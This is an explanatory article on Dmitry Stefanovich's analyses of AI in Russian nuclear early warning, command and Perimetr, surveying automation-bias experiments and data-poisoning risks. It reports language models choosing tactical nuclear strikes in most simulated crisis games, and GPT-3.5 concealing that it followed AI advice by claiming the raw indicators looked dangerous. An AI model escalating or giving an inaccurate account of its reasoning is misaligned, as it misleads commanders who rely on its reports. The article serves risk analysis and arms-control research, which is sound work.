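# Dmitry Stefanovich on artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and nuclear command and control

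## Stefanovich's writings and the terms he works with

Dmitry Stefanovich is a Russian researcher who studies strategic weapons, arms control and the effect of new technologies on relations between nuclear powers. He works in Moscow at the Center for International Security of the Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Since 2019 he has published a handful of short texts on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces, covering its use in missile attack detection, advice to commanders, the launch order and the weapons themselves. He worries most that officers will still make the decisions but will see the situation only through a machine's conclusions.

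Stefanovich trained in international relations at MEPhI, the Moscow nuclear engineering university, where he concentrated on scientific and technological cooperation, according to IMEMO's profile page, *Dmitry Stefanovich*. In 2019 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Hamburg's institute for peace research, in a programme on arms control and emerging technologies. He and colleagues run Vatfor, an international security project with its own Telegram channel, according to PIR Center, a Russian think tank on whose advisory board he sits. He has also taken part in Track II dialogue, talks between experts from different countries who do not represent their governments. The Russian press often quotes him on nuclear matters, most recently in a November 2026 report on American nuclear plans by the radio station Говорит Москва, *Эксперт РАН рассказал о стремлении властей США «укрепить ядерное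 сдерживание»*.

Five of his texts matter here:

- **2019.** In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, Stefanovich surveys for general readers where the Russian forces use AI or plan to, from logistics to weapons.
- **April 2020.** "Artificial intelligence advances in Russian strategic weapons" is a shorter, footnoted version of that survey for specialists abroad. It is a chapter in Topychkanov's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020).
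- **2021.** *30+ лет стратегической стабильности* ("Thirty-plus years of strategic stability") traces how the idea of strategic stability, and the forces behind it, changed after the Cold War. He deliberately leaves the evolution of automated command systems out of it.
- **Early 2025.** *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, in the journal Russia in Global Affairs, sets AI beside hypersonic weapons and military space technology and looks for ways to limit the harm.
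- **September 2026.** *Стабильная стратегичность* ("Stable strategicness", a play on "strategic stability"), in the journal's Russian-language counterpart, Россия в глобальной политике, takes up the changing meaning of the term in a world with several great powers.

The first two texts grew out of the same workshop and share most of their argument, sometimes sentence for sentence, so they count as one analysis. In Sputnik's *专家：人工智能可简化大规模杀伤性武器的制造过程* (2026), a Chinese-language news item, Stefanovich said that AI can greatly simplify the making of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, citing reports by the American AI company Anthropic about groups, and sometimes states, that use AI to develop weapons, missiles and drones. His longer texts deal with what AI does inside existing arsenals rather than with who can build weapons.

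### The SIPRI project

The 2020 chapter is part of a two-year project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". In machine learning, a program picks up statistical patterns from data, so people don't have to write every rule by hand. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. SIPRI held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka and published a volume of essays for each region: Euro-Atlantic (May 2019), East Asian (October 2019) and South Asian (April 2020). The institute's own researchers then wrote the final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, June 2020).

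Stefanovich's chapter is the written form of a talk he gave at the third workshop, which SIPRI and the Pathfinder Foundation held in Colombo on 25–26 February 2019. This is why a book on South Asia includes a five-page account of Russia that never mentions India or Pakistan. Topychkanov, the editor, wanted the volume to cover outside countries that matter to the region as sources of threat or of technology and ideas.

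Its evidence is thin, as one would expect with this subject. Ten footnotes cite a Kremlin transcript, the Defence Ministry's online encyclopaedia, Russian news reports, a military journal article, a conference paper and the earlier SIPRI volumes. None is a technical description of a nuclear command system in service, and nearly all date from 2019 or before.

For the project as a whole, Boulanin and colleagues concluded that nuclear-armed states would probably adopt AI slowly, and that it could stabilise or destabilise relations depending on the region. They found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, but warned that a state might react dangerously to a rival's AI programme before the programme had produced anything usable.

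### Strategic stability, command and early warning

Stefanovich prefers to define strategic stability narrowly, as a situation in which no nuclear power has an incentive to strike first. He traces this definition to a 1990 joint statement by the Soviet Union and the United States.

Suppose, for illustration, that two hostile states have 100 missiles each. If a surprise attack by one would still leave the other with 40, enough to destroy the attacker's cities, neither gains by striking first. Now suppose that better targeting cuts the survivors to two, and that missile defences can stop both. The situation is then unstable, even if neither government wants a war. The stronger state might be tempted to strike first, and the weaker one, knowing this, has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its missiles.

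Others define strategic stability much more broadly. Stefanovich opens *Стабильная стратегичность* by contrasting the narrow readings with the broad ones, and calls the narrow ones the most elegant. As an example of a broad reading, he notes that the leadership of Russia's Defence Ministry sometimes counts international terrorism and the struggle over information among the factors of strategic stability. He also cites a 2023 American report on US strategic posture, which defines stability as a situation where states that threaten each other's existence see neither a pressing need nor a real opportunity to advance their interests by force at the other's expense. China has added the variants "global strategic stability", used in joint statements with Russia, and "constructive strategic stability", proposed as a basis for relations with the United States.

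Even the narrow sense of the term is defined in different ways. Russia's Foreign Ministry, as Stefanovich described its position in 2021, stresses that nuclear forces must survive a first strike and that their warheads must then be certain to reach the enemy's territory. Boulanin and colleagues say they use the term "in the narrowest sense", but they also require that there be no incentive to build up a nuclear force, which Stefanovich's formula leaves out.

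The choice of definition affects what counts as an AI problem. Under the narrow definition, AI matters when it makes a first strike look more promising or more necessary, for instance by finding hidden missiles or raising a false alarm. The Defence Ministry's definition would also cover AI-generated propaganda. The narrow definition is easier to test, but Stefanovich acknowledges in *Disruptive Technologies* that focusing on avoiding the first nuclear strike does nothing to prevent fighting below that threshold, where new technologies offer more and more options.

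Early-warning systems and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) connect stability with computing. An early-warning system consists of the satellites and radars that detect a missile attack and the centres that interpret their data. NC3 is the wider arrangement of people, procedures, sensors and links through which a state decides on nuclear use and transmits the order. In an attack, sensors register launches, a warning centre judges whether they are real and where the missiles are heading, the leadership decides, and communication links carry the decision to submarines, aircraft and missile crews. Boulanin and colleagues put the time available for all this at minutes to a few hours, which is why the Soviet Union and the United States looked to automation as early as the 1960s.

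In his 2021 article, Stefanovich listed early warning among the established elements of strategic stability, along with the forces themselves, missile defence, doctrine and treaties. He put the condition of command systems on a second list, of elements he thought analysts now had to add.

### What the Russian military means by AI

Stefanovich takes his definition of military AI from the online encyclopaedia of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the branch of the Russian armed forces that operates land-based intercontinental missiles. The entry, which was online by 2011, describes military AI as a field of research that develops models, systems and devices "imitating human intellectual activity (perception and logical inference)" in warfare. It lists three main areas. Knowledge-based systems apply facts and rules that people have written down. Neural systems learn from examples. Heuristic search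 systems explore possible courses of action, using rules of thumb to discard unpromising ones early, as a chess program does.

The Rocket Forces' particular interests, in the same entry, include decision-support systems (software that assesses a situation or proposes options to a person who decides), "intelligent" weapons with on-board control, and expert systems. An expert system is the most developed kind of knowledge-based system, and the chapter in Topychkanov's volume lists its parts:

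- a knowledge base, which holds facts and rules about one subject;
- an inference engine, which applies the rules to the case at hand;
- a language component, through which the user puts questions and receives answers;
- software for adding new knowledge;
- an explanation component, which shows how the system reached its result.

An invented maintenance example shows how the knowledge base and the inference engine work together. The knowledge base of a system for maintaining a cooling unit contains two rules. Rule 1: if the temperature is above 60 degrees and the pump pressure is normal, suspect the fan. Rule 2: if the fan is suspect and draws no current, replace it. A technician enters 68 degrees, normal pressure and zero current. The inference engine applies rule 1, then rule 2, and recommends replacing the fan. If the technician asks why, the system prints the two rules and the three readings.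 An engineer who thinks rule 1 is wrong can find and change it.

A neural network handles the same unit without any rules. Its designers feed it records of many units, each with a note of whether the unit soon failed, and an algorithm adjusts numerical weights until the outputs fit the records. In the smallest possible network the three readings might enter as deviations from normal: 1.5 for temperature, 0.1 for pressure, −2.0 for current. Training has produced the weights 0.8, −0.3 and −1.1 and a constant of −1. The sum is

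0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 1.1 × 2.0 − 1 = 2.37,

and a standard function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 turns this into 0.91, a 91 per cent chance of failure. With three weights a person can still follow the sum. Working networks have anything from thousands of weights to many billions, in layers, and no single weight stands for a statement such as "suspect the fan".

The two designs also fail differently. An expert system fails where a rule is missing or wrong, and the chain of reasoning it prints helps people find the fault. A network gives an answer even for readings unlike anything in its training data. Boulanin and colleagues call such systems black boxes because engineers can observe the inputs and outputs but have trouble understanding the steps between. As a result, a system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Today's language models are neural networks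 that can also write out reasons for their answers, but those reasons are themselves output and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

The encyclopaedia entry therefore describes two technologies that differ considerably in how well they can be checked, and its emphasis on expert systems is dated. Edward Feigenbaum introduced the first expert system in 1965, companies took up the idea in the 1980s, and the market then collapsed. The machine learning boom came after the entry went online. Stefanovich remarked in 2019 that the definition is somewhat limited and fits "narrow" AI, which performs one bounded task. He still took the entry's existence as proof that the Russian military pays attention to AI, though the entry alone hardly proves that. He had better evidence from ERA, then a new military research centre, whose priorities included neural networks and intelligent data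 processing.

By 2025 his own description of AI had changed with the field and no longer included the imitation of human reasoning. *Disruptive Technologies* presents AI as a set of advances, mostly in software and not always connected, used for the automated processing of large amounts of data and for autonomous decision-making.

### AI at headquarters and AI on board

Stefanovich's most useful distinction is between AI at headquarters, which helps people reach decisions and carry them out, and on-board AI, which guides or controls the weapon it is inside. *Щербинин*, a November 2026 report by the Russian military television channel Звезда on the deputy defence minister Dmitry Shcherbinin, makes the same distinction between AI that helps in commanding forces and AI that helps in directly controlling weapons and equipment.

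In the chapter he calls the distinction crucial because the two domains have different kinds and degrees of protection against mistakes. He gives that reason in a single sentence and does not list the protections, but his examples suggest much of what they are. At headquarters a person stands between the software's output and any action, and can ask for other data or refuse the advice. That protection weakens when everything the person knows comes from machines, which is the danger he stresses. AI on board a weapon may have no person to consult. A hypersonic glide vehicle in the atmosphere builds up a layer of plasma, electrically charged gas, that interferes with signals to and from it. An underwater drone may never receive a message, or an adversary may intercept the signal and learn where the drone is. Protection for on-board AI therefore has to come mostly before launch, through design,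 testing and limits on what the weapon may do.

The phrase "human in the loop" means that a system cannot complete an action without a person's decision. It thus covers two quite different situations. A person can examine every recommendation from advisory software, but the last decision a person makes about a missile that steers itself beyond the reach of signals is to launch it.

In 2025 Stefanovich called this division rough and said it breaks down especially with drone swarms. Each drone in a swarm steers itself, which is an on-board task, but the swarm may also divide targets among its members, which a headquarters would otherwise do.

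The 2025 article adds a second grouping, which sorts military technology in general by function. Support technologies, such as supercomputers, quantum technologies and satellites, help to maintain arsenals, plan operations and find targets. Combat technologies, such as new engines for hypersonic missiles, go into the weapons that strike. Universal technologies, such as machine learning for data analysis, AI in logistics, and new materials and propellants, serve both purposes. AI also appears under combat technologies, since he mentions "smart" on-board control both there and among the results of universal technologies.

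He also declines to label any of these technologies strictly stabilising or destabilising. The effect depends on how a state uses the technology, and nearly every move provokes a countermove. A state can use the same supercomputer to maintain its warheads without test explosions and to plan strikes in finer detail.

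## Early warning and advice to commanders

Stefanovich regards early warning as the critical area for machine analysis in nuclear forces. He describes software that would take in sensor data, estimate an attack's size, origin and possible purpose, forecast the damage and draw up possible responses. If the leadership then turned to retaliation, software would help move forces out of danger and improve the strike plan. The 2019 article and the 2020 chapter each cover these tasks in a few sentences, without explaining how software would perform them or where it might go wrong. Most of the detail therefore has to come from other authors and from engineering knowledge.

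### From sensor data to a strike plan

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Machine learning could help distinguish a launch from a forest fire or glare, and could merge satellite and radar data into one picture (sensor fusion). The training data is the weak point, because engineers have recordings of test launches and space launches but none of a large nuclear attack. They have to train the systems on simulations and hope that a real attack would look similar.

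The next task is to assess the threat. In SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer point out that predictive software may do well where physical laws govern the outcome, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but may fail where it has to infer intentions from actions. Counting missiles and tracing them back to a launch area is mostly physics, although for a submarine launch that area is only a patch of sea. Intent is much harder to judge, because six incoming missiles might be a limited strike, the start of a larger one or an unauthorised launch, and there is no record of past nuclear wars from which a program could learn the difference.

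A damage forecast combines the predicted impact points with a map of silos, bases and command posts, and estimates what will be lost and when. Leaders would have good reason to want one, because they can wait to respond if most of their force will survive. But any error in the threat assessment carries over into the forecast. A radar track also doesn't show whether a warhead is nuclear, and many missiles, including Russia's Iskander, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

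Leaders with only minutes to spare will probably choose from the response options the software lists, so an option it leaves out, such as waiting for data from another radar, may not be considered. Language models have also tended to escalate in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear launch. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though GPT-5.2 tended to limit its strikes to military targets. The models played the leaders themselves, so the result is evidence about what such systems might propose, but not about whether a commander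 would accept it.

Software could also assign routes and hiding places to road-mobile missiles faster than a staff could. However, an adversary watching by satellite may mistake missiles leaving their garrisons for preparation for a first strike. Optimising the strike plan means matching the surviving missiles to targets and recalculating as losses are reported. The optimiser does not check its inputs, so if the threat assessment identifies the wrong country, the program will optimise a strike on that country.

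### How much of this is in use

Stefanovich wrote in 2019 that elements of AI already supported decisions about Russia's strategic nuclear forces. His evidence is two Russian studies, both about supply and maintenance.

In the 2015 study, A. V. Isaev and three co-authors proposed a model of an automated system for supplying the Rocket Forces' road-mobile missile units in peacetime and wartime. They estimated that the system could improve control, make communications more stable under electronic jamming and reduce how much information units have to transmit. Stefanovich describes a mathematical model and does not report that the system was deployed.

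In the 2018 study, O. V. Gaivoronsky and two colleagues built a neural network to predict how much longer a piece of Rocket Forces equipment will work. They tested it in a full-scale experiment, but on civilian air conditioning. Stefanovich expects such forecasts to be very useful because the Rocket Forces operate a lot of old equipment and have repeatedly extended the service life of their missiles. That is reasonable, and a mistake usually does little harm, since it means that someone replaces a part too early or a machine breaks down. But predicting when an air conditioner will fail is very different from judging whether a nuclear attack has begun.

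Stefanovich cites almost nothing on early warning. The 2019 article gives no source. The passage on decision support and sensor fusion in the chapter in Topychkanov's volume has one footnote, to a news item about a monitoring system for Russia's national defence management centre, which is different from the missile-warning network. He also writes about warning mostly in terms of what AI "may" or "will" do. His claim about present use could still be true in a weak sense, since the Rocket Forces' own definition of AI includes rule-based expert systems, and secrecy may explain why he found no better sources. But the claim isn't good evidence that machine learning already helps to judge whether Russia is under attack.

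The United States has published more about its plans. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a scheme to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services. AI is central to how the scheme organises and analyses incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the scheme.

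### A person in the loop who sees only machine output

Stefanovich's central warning is that a person will still assess the situation, decide and order the use of weapons, but may do so on what the chapter calls "data provided exclusively by the machines". He adds that this could happen inadvertently. Officers who read the machines' assessments could stop doing their own analysis without anyone deciding to hand it over.

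Officers have always relied on machines to detect distant missile launches, but AI changes how much interpretation takes place before the information reaches a person. An officer who has a satellite image and a radar track can compare them, but one who sees only "attack, 94 per cent" has little basis for accepting or rejecting it.

Some invented numbers, which are not Stefanovich's, show what is at stake. Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000. The warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Ten million such days would contain 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990. The other 9,999,000 days would produce 9,999 false alarms. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is therefore

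990 / (990 + 9,999) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 per cent, even though the system is right on more than 99.8 per cent of days. What a second opinion adds depends on where it comes from:

| What the leaders have | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| One alarm, and an officer who agrees after reading the same output | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two alarms, where the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 5,000 | 16% |
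| Two independent alarms | 980 | 10 | 99% |

"Independent" here means that whatever misled the first system does not make the second more likely to err. The officer in the second row agrees with every alarm, true or false, so the agreement is no evidence that an alarm is true. To be useful, the officer needs another sensor or some knowledge that the software lacks.

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when the computers reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the warnings. Petrov judged the alarm to be false and told his superiors so. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that he had no confirmation from ground radars.

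The five reported launches all came from one satellite system with one flaw, so they were little stronger as evidence than a single alarm. Petrov based his doubts on things the satellites had not supplied. If fusion software had combined everything into one percentage, he would have had less to reason from. Good software, though, might have lowered the percentage itself because the radars had detected no missiles. People remember Petrov because he was right, but an officer with the same doubts during a real attack would have delayed the response.

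### Experiments on following machine advice

Researchers have begun to test whether people faced with a machine's advice behave as Petrov did, and their results conflict. The experiment closest to his situation comes from Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. For each crisis they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received what they believed was an AI's risk assessment. After each of the first four crises they learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI assessment gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

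Among participants whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI. In the group that had seen the AI make one glaring mistake in an earlier crisis, 9.1 per cent launched, which suggests that training with simulated failures might protect operators. However, the groups were small, and 68 per cent of the participants reported no relevant expertise. Tao also had no group with a human adviser, so participants may have been responding to the adviser's good record and might have followed a human with the same record.

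*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the trials counted, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimated the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent when they counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

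An Israeli study had similar results. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, covers two experiments with a replica of a real system that recommends targets. The 2,015 participants were Israeli military personnel, and they tended to distrust the machine, above all when a strike threatened many civilians, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. He writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that the difference disappeared once they received more detail. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

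People may behave differently in a real war. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed to reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had taken as little as 20 seconds to approve a suggestion from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected combatants. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reporting of such short approval times was probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

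These results weaken the idea that officers automatically obey software, but they weaken Stefanovich's warning less than they might seem to. In the West Point experiment, every participant looked at the aircraft and made a judgement before receiving any advice. The figures on wrong and rejected advice leave out the harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and participants couldn't check the answer for themselves. An officer who sees only a machine's conclusion is always in that position. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more errors from trusting automation when it is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A warning system that has worked well for years would create that kind of trust.

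More explanation may help, depending on who or what provides it. Tao ran the same crises on two older language models, ten times for each condition. In the fifth crisis, GPT-3.5 never launched without AI advice, but launched nine times out of ten with advice from an AI that had so far been reliable. In five of those nine cases, it didn't mention the advice and wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. An officer reading that explanation would think a second system had reached the same view from the raw data. Tao therefore recommends running such systems in parallel and never feeding the output of one into another.

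### Interference with the source data

Stefanovich's second warning follows from the first, because an adversary gains more by corrupting machine assessments if officers rely on them. He names as targets the systems that carry source data to the decision-support software and the software itself. An attacker might send false signals to a sensor, alter data on the way to headquarters or tamper with the examples from which a network learns. Another chapter in Topychkanov's volume, on India, discusses this last method, which it calls data poisoning.

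He had examined the problem more closely in an article on cyber threats to nuclear weapons, written in response to a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The report appeared in Russian in early summer 2019. In one of its scenarios, warning systems give false indications of a nuclear attack during a crisis. Stefanovich found this realistic but simplified. He argued that a warning system has many elements and that a state is very unlikely to retaliate based on only one of them. He thought the chance that all of them would fail, or that hackers would make them all show the same thing, was very low. But he added that a military crisis between nuclear powers makes a hasty decision more likely.

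The invented numbers support both halves of that answer. Two independent alarms are hard to fake because an attacker has to deceive two different systems in the same way at the same time. In a crisis, however, leaders may already put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. A single alarm from the same equipment would then raise that to 91 per cent, and they may see no need to wait for a second.

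He doesn't connect this argument with his writing on AI, though the two are in tension. Having many separate elements provides the safety he describes only if they stay separate until a person compares them. Sensor fusion combines them in one program, and a bug or an attacker who corrupts that program can make every source appear to agree. A state that adopts fusion software would therefore do well to keep a direct feed from each sensor to the people on duty, even if they rarely look at it.

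An adversary can also remove a source of warning data. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Ukraine has used drones with AI to strike Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Losing a radar leaves one fewer way to check warnings from satellites, though it does not produce a false alarm.

Stefanovich considers the most important defence to be trained personnel who know their equipment thoroughly and practise basic digital hygiene. He also worries that components from foreign manufacturers might contain hidden hardware. He expects less from international rules, because states want to keep the option of interfering with one another's systems. A state that finds malicious code can't reliably tell its purpose, because the same code can be used for spying or sabotage. If such code turned up in a warning network during a crisis, the leadership would have to guess whether someone was spying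 on the network or was about to disable it.

### Minutes for decision

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. Detecting the launch, confirming it by radar, holding an emergency conference and transmitting orders use up much of that time. By common estimates, a leader who wants to launch before the warheads land has about 10 minutes to decide, and may have far less if the attack comes from a submarine.

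In his 2019 and 2020 texts on AI, Stefanovich says little directly about early warning and advice to commanders. He expects software to produce a response scenario quickly and counts that as a benefit. He doesn't discuss what leaders would do with the minutes saved.

Leaders might use the time AI saves to think. The missile's flight time is fixed, so if software cut the analysis from eight minutes to three, they would have five more minutes to wait for data from another radar or call the other capital. Chernavskikh and Palayer argue instead that AI may push decision makers to react faster, making misperception and overreaction more likely. Their study deals mainly with AI outside nuclear systems, which can still speed up a conventional war that grows into a nuclear crisis. According to RBC's *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), The Economist made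 a related argument that when opposing armies both use AI, their machines may act faster than people can judge the consequences, and a clash could escalate out of control.

The evidence from conventional war favours the pessimists. Kahn and colleagues describe reports that during the war against Iran, the American targeting software, the Maven Smart System, gave commanders information for decisions in minutes rather than the hours or days it used to take. The United States used the time saved to attack thousands of targets in a short period. Shereshevsky illustrates the same effect with a human staff that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day. But the comparison with nuclear warning is imperfect, because a targeting staff has a reason to work through its list faster, while a leader facing a possible nuclear attack has only one decision to make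 and good reason to take time over it.

Chernavskikh and Palayer expect a mistaken machine assessment to be less dangerous in states with slower launch arrangements, because people have longer to discover the mistake. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes, before incoming warheads arrive. France has no such policy, and China and India, which have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, usually store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime. Chernavskikh and Palayer also suggest that several people should have to authorise each critical step, and that operators should be able to check information against several sources and systems. Both measures take time, and Russia and the United States have the least because they plan to launch on warning.

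## The launch order: Perimetr, delegation to machines and promises of human control

Launch on warning fails if the warheads land before the president decides, or kill the president first. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, called Dead Hand in the West, for that situation. Stefanovich spends only one paragraph on the system in each of his early texts on AI, but there he makes his most alarming forecast, that Russia might hand launch authority to a machine.

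A launch order would normally go through Kazbek, the computerised command network of Russia's nuclear forces. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a portable terminal called Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase". According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), permission to launch takes effect only when at least two of these terminals have sent a code. Perimetr is the backup in case Kazbek is destroyed.

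### How Perimetr is believed to work

The most familiar account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former Rocket Forces officer who helped build the system and described it to the American magazine Wired in 2009. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises what he said. John Borrie gives a similar description in SIPRI's *Cold war lessons for automation in nuclear weapon systems*, a chapter of the institute's 2019 Euro-Atlantic volume. The steps are:

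1. In a crisis, senior officials switch the system on.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet (now Russian) territory.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it can still reach the leadership. If it can, the leaders decide.
4. If it can't, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, whatever their rank.
5. If those officers decide to retaliate, they fire signal rockets, which carry radio transmitters and broadcast launch orders to the surviving silos, submarines and bombers.

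Soviet planners apparently thought this would make war less likely, because a leader who trusts the backup can wait to see whether a warning is real. Borrie stresses that the system followed simple if–then conditions and that nothing in it was intelligent, and compares it to an automated telephone exchange. Ryabikhin mentions a claim that AI software forms the system's core, but calls it unconfirmed.

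The signal rockets are the best-documented part of Perimetr. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), a former US Air Force officer who studied nuclear command, identified the launches as an exercise of the system. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian Defence Ministry's website, dates the system's introduction to 1986, while the SIPRI volume gives 1985. Russia took Perimetr out of operation in 1995, according to Petr Topychkanov's chapter in that volume. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Rocket Forces, confirmed that it was on duty.

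Officials have said almost nothing about how Perimetr works. Asked in 2018 whether the system was still effective, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that its codes and algorithms were not discussed even in the highest offices. In its report, *Diplomat describes Russia’s nuclear arms control system as effective and secure* (2018), the news agency TASS adds that the system can respond to an attack automatically, but Ryabkov didn't say so himself.

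The sensors, the check on communications and the bunker crew are therefore known only from former insiders and the researchers who talked to them, and their accounts conflict on who gives the final order. Yarynich says the crew does. Topychkanov describes a system that can also put itself on alert. It then requests a yes or no from the General Staff, the nuclear briefcase and the command centres of the Rocket Forces, and starts the retaliation itself if nobody answers. Authorised people can cancel the process at any stage if they are alive and can still communicate with the system. The book *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, edited by Pavel Podvig, says that the full system never went into use and only the signal rockets did. Blair wrote that Perimetr allowed thousands of warheads to be launched "automatically", which could mean that a machine makes the decision or only that the missiles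 launch on the rockets' signal without further action by their crews.

Even the version with a crew may leave little room for judgement. Borrie quotes a description of the duty officers as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". They have drilled the checklist many times, their superiors have already given permission, and every condition on the list has been met. But Petrov also had a procedure in 1983, and he used his own judgement.

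### Stefanovich's two versions

Stefanovich's view is less dramatic than the name Dead Hand suggests. He thinks that people remain in the loop, that a machine issuing and executing launch orders by itself is only a theoretical possibility, and that Perimetr with its signal rockets is better understood as another layer of nuclear command. But he also thinks full automation is technically feasible, and that delegation to the machine could come back if strategic stability worsened quickly. The 2020 chapter in Topychkanov's South Asian volume goes further than the 2019 article on several points:

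| | 2019 article | 2020 chapter |
|---|---|---|
| People in the loop | A human "always remains" part of the chain | Humans remain in the loop "at present" |
| Full automation | Feasible | Feasible, and elements "may be in place already" |
| What could bring delegation | A rapid deterioration in strategic stability | The same, for example if the United States deploys intermediate- and shorter-range missiles in Europe |

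Stefanovich gives no source for the remark about elements already in place. It is easy to accept in a weak sense, because a rocket that transmits launch orders to missiles across the country is an element of an automated launch. Saying that the machinery for starting a launch without people is installed and ready would be a much bigger claim. On Perimetr in general, he refers readers to Borrie and Topychkanov, and Topychkanov does allow for fully automated operation.

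If Yarynich is right, Perimetr already involves pre-delegation, since junior officers receive an authority that normally belongs to the president. Stefanovich has in mind a further step, delegation to a machine that would operate without those officers.

His source for the example of American missiles is a November 2018 interview with General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Rocket Forces. Russia's Interfax agency reported the interview, and the blog Russian Defense Policy translated that report in *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* (2018). Yesin said that Perimetr was working and had even been improved. He also said that few missiles would be left for it to launch after an American first strike, and that if the United States deployed missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of pre-emptive attack. Interfax's report has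 nothing about giving a machine authority to launch.

The interview therefore supports Stefanovich's account of the trigger but not of its consequence. Topychkanov read the same interview and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that a pre-emptive doctrine needs carefully calibrated plans for limited strikes and would reduce the role of a system built for mass retaliation after the leadership is gone. Pre-emption and automatic retaliation respond to the same fear, so a state that relies on one has less need of the other.

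A better argument for Stefanovich's forecast comes from Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, in the same SIPRI volume. He expects states to automate more when they doubt their forces would survive a first strike, because they fear losing their leaders and communications before they can respond. Missiles based in Europe would increase that fear in Russia because they would reach Moscow much sooner than missiles from the United States. But Horowitz is reasoning about incentives in general and has no evidence of a Russian plan.

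### Missiles in Europe since 2020

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it. Russia then declared a moratorium, promising not to deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first.

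In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that temporary deployments of American long-range missiles, including Tomahawk cruise missiles, would begin in Germany in 2026. Four months later Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 Russia's Foreign Ministry said the country no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American deployments and plans in Europe and Asia. In February 2026 PIR Center's *Old Continent, New Problems* still listed what the German deployment would entail among the open questions of European security.

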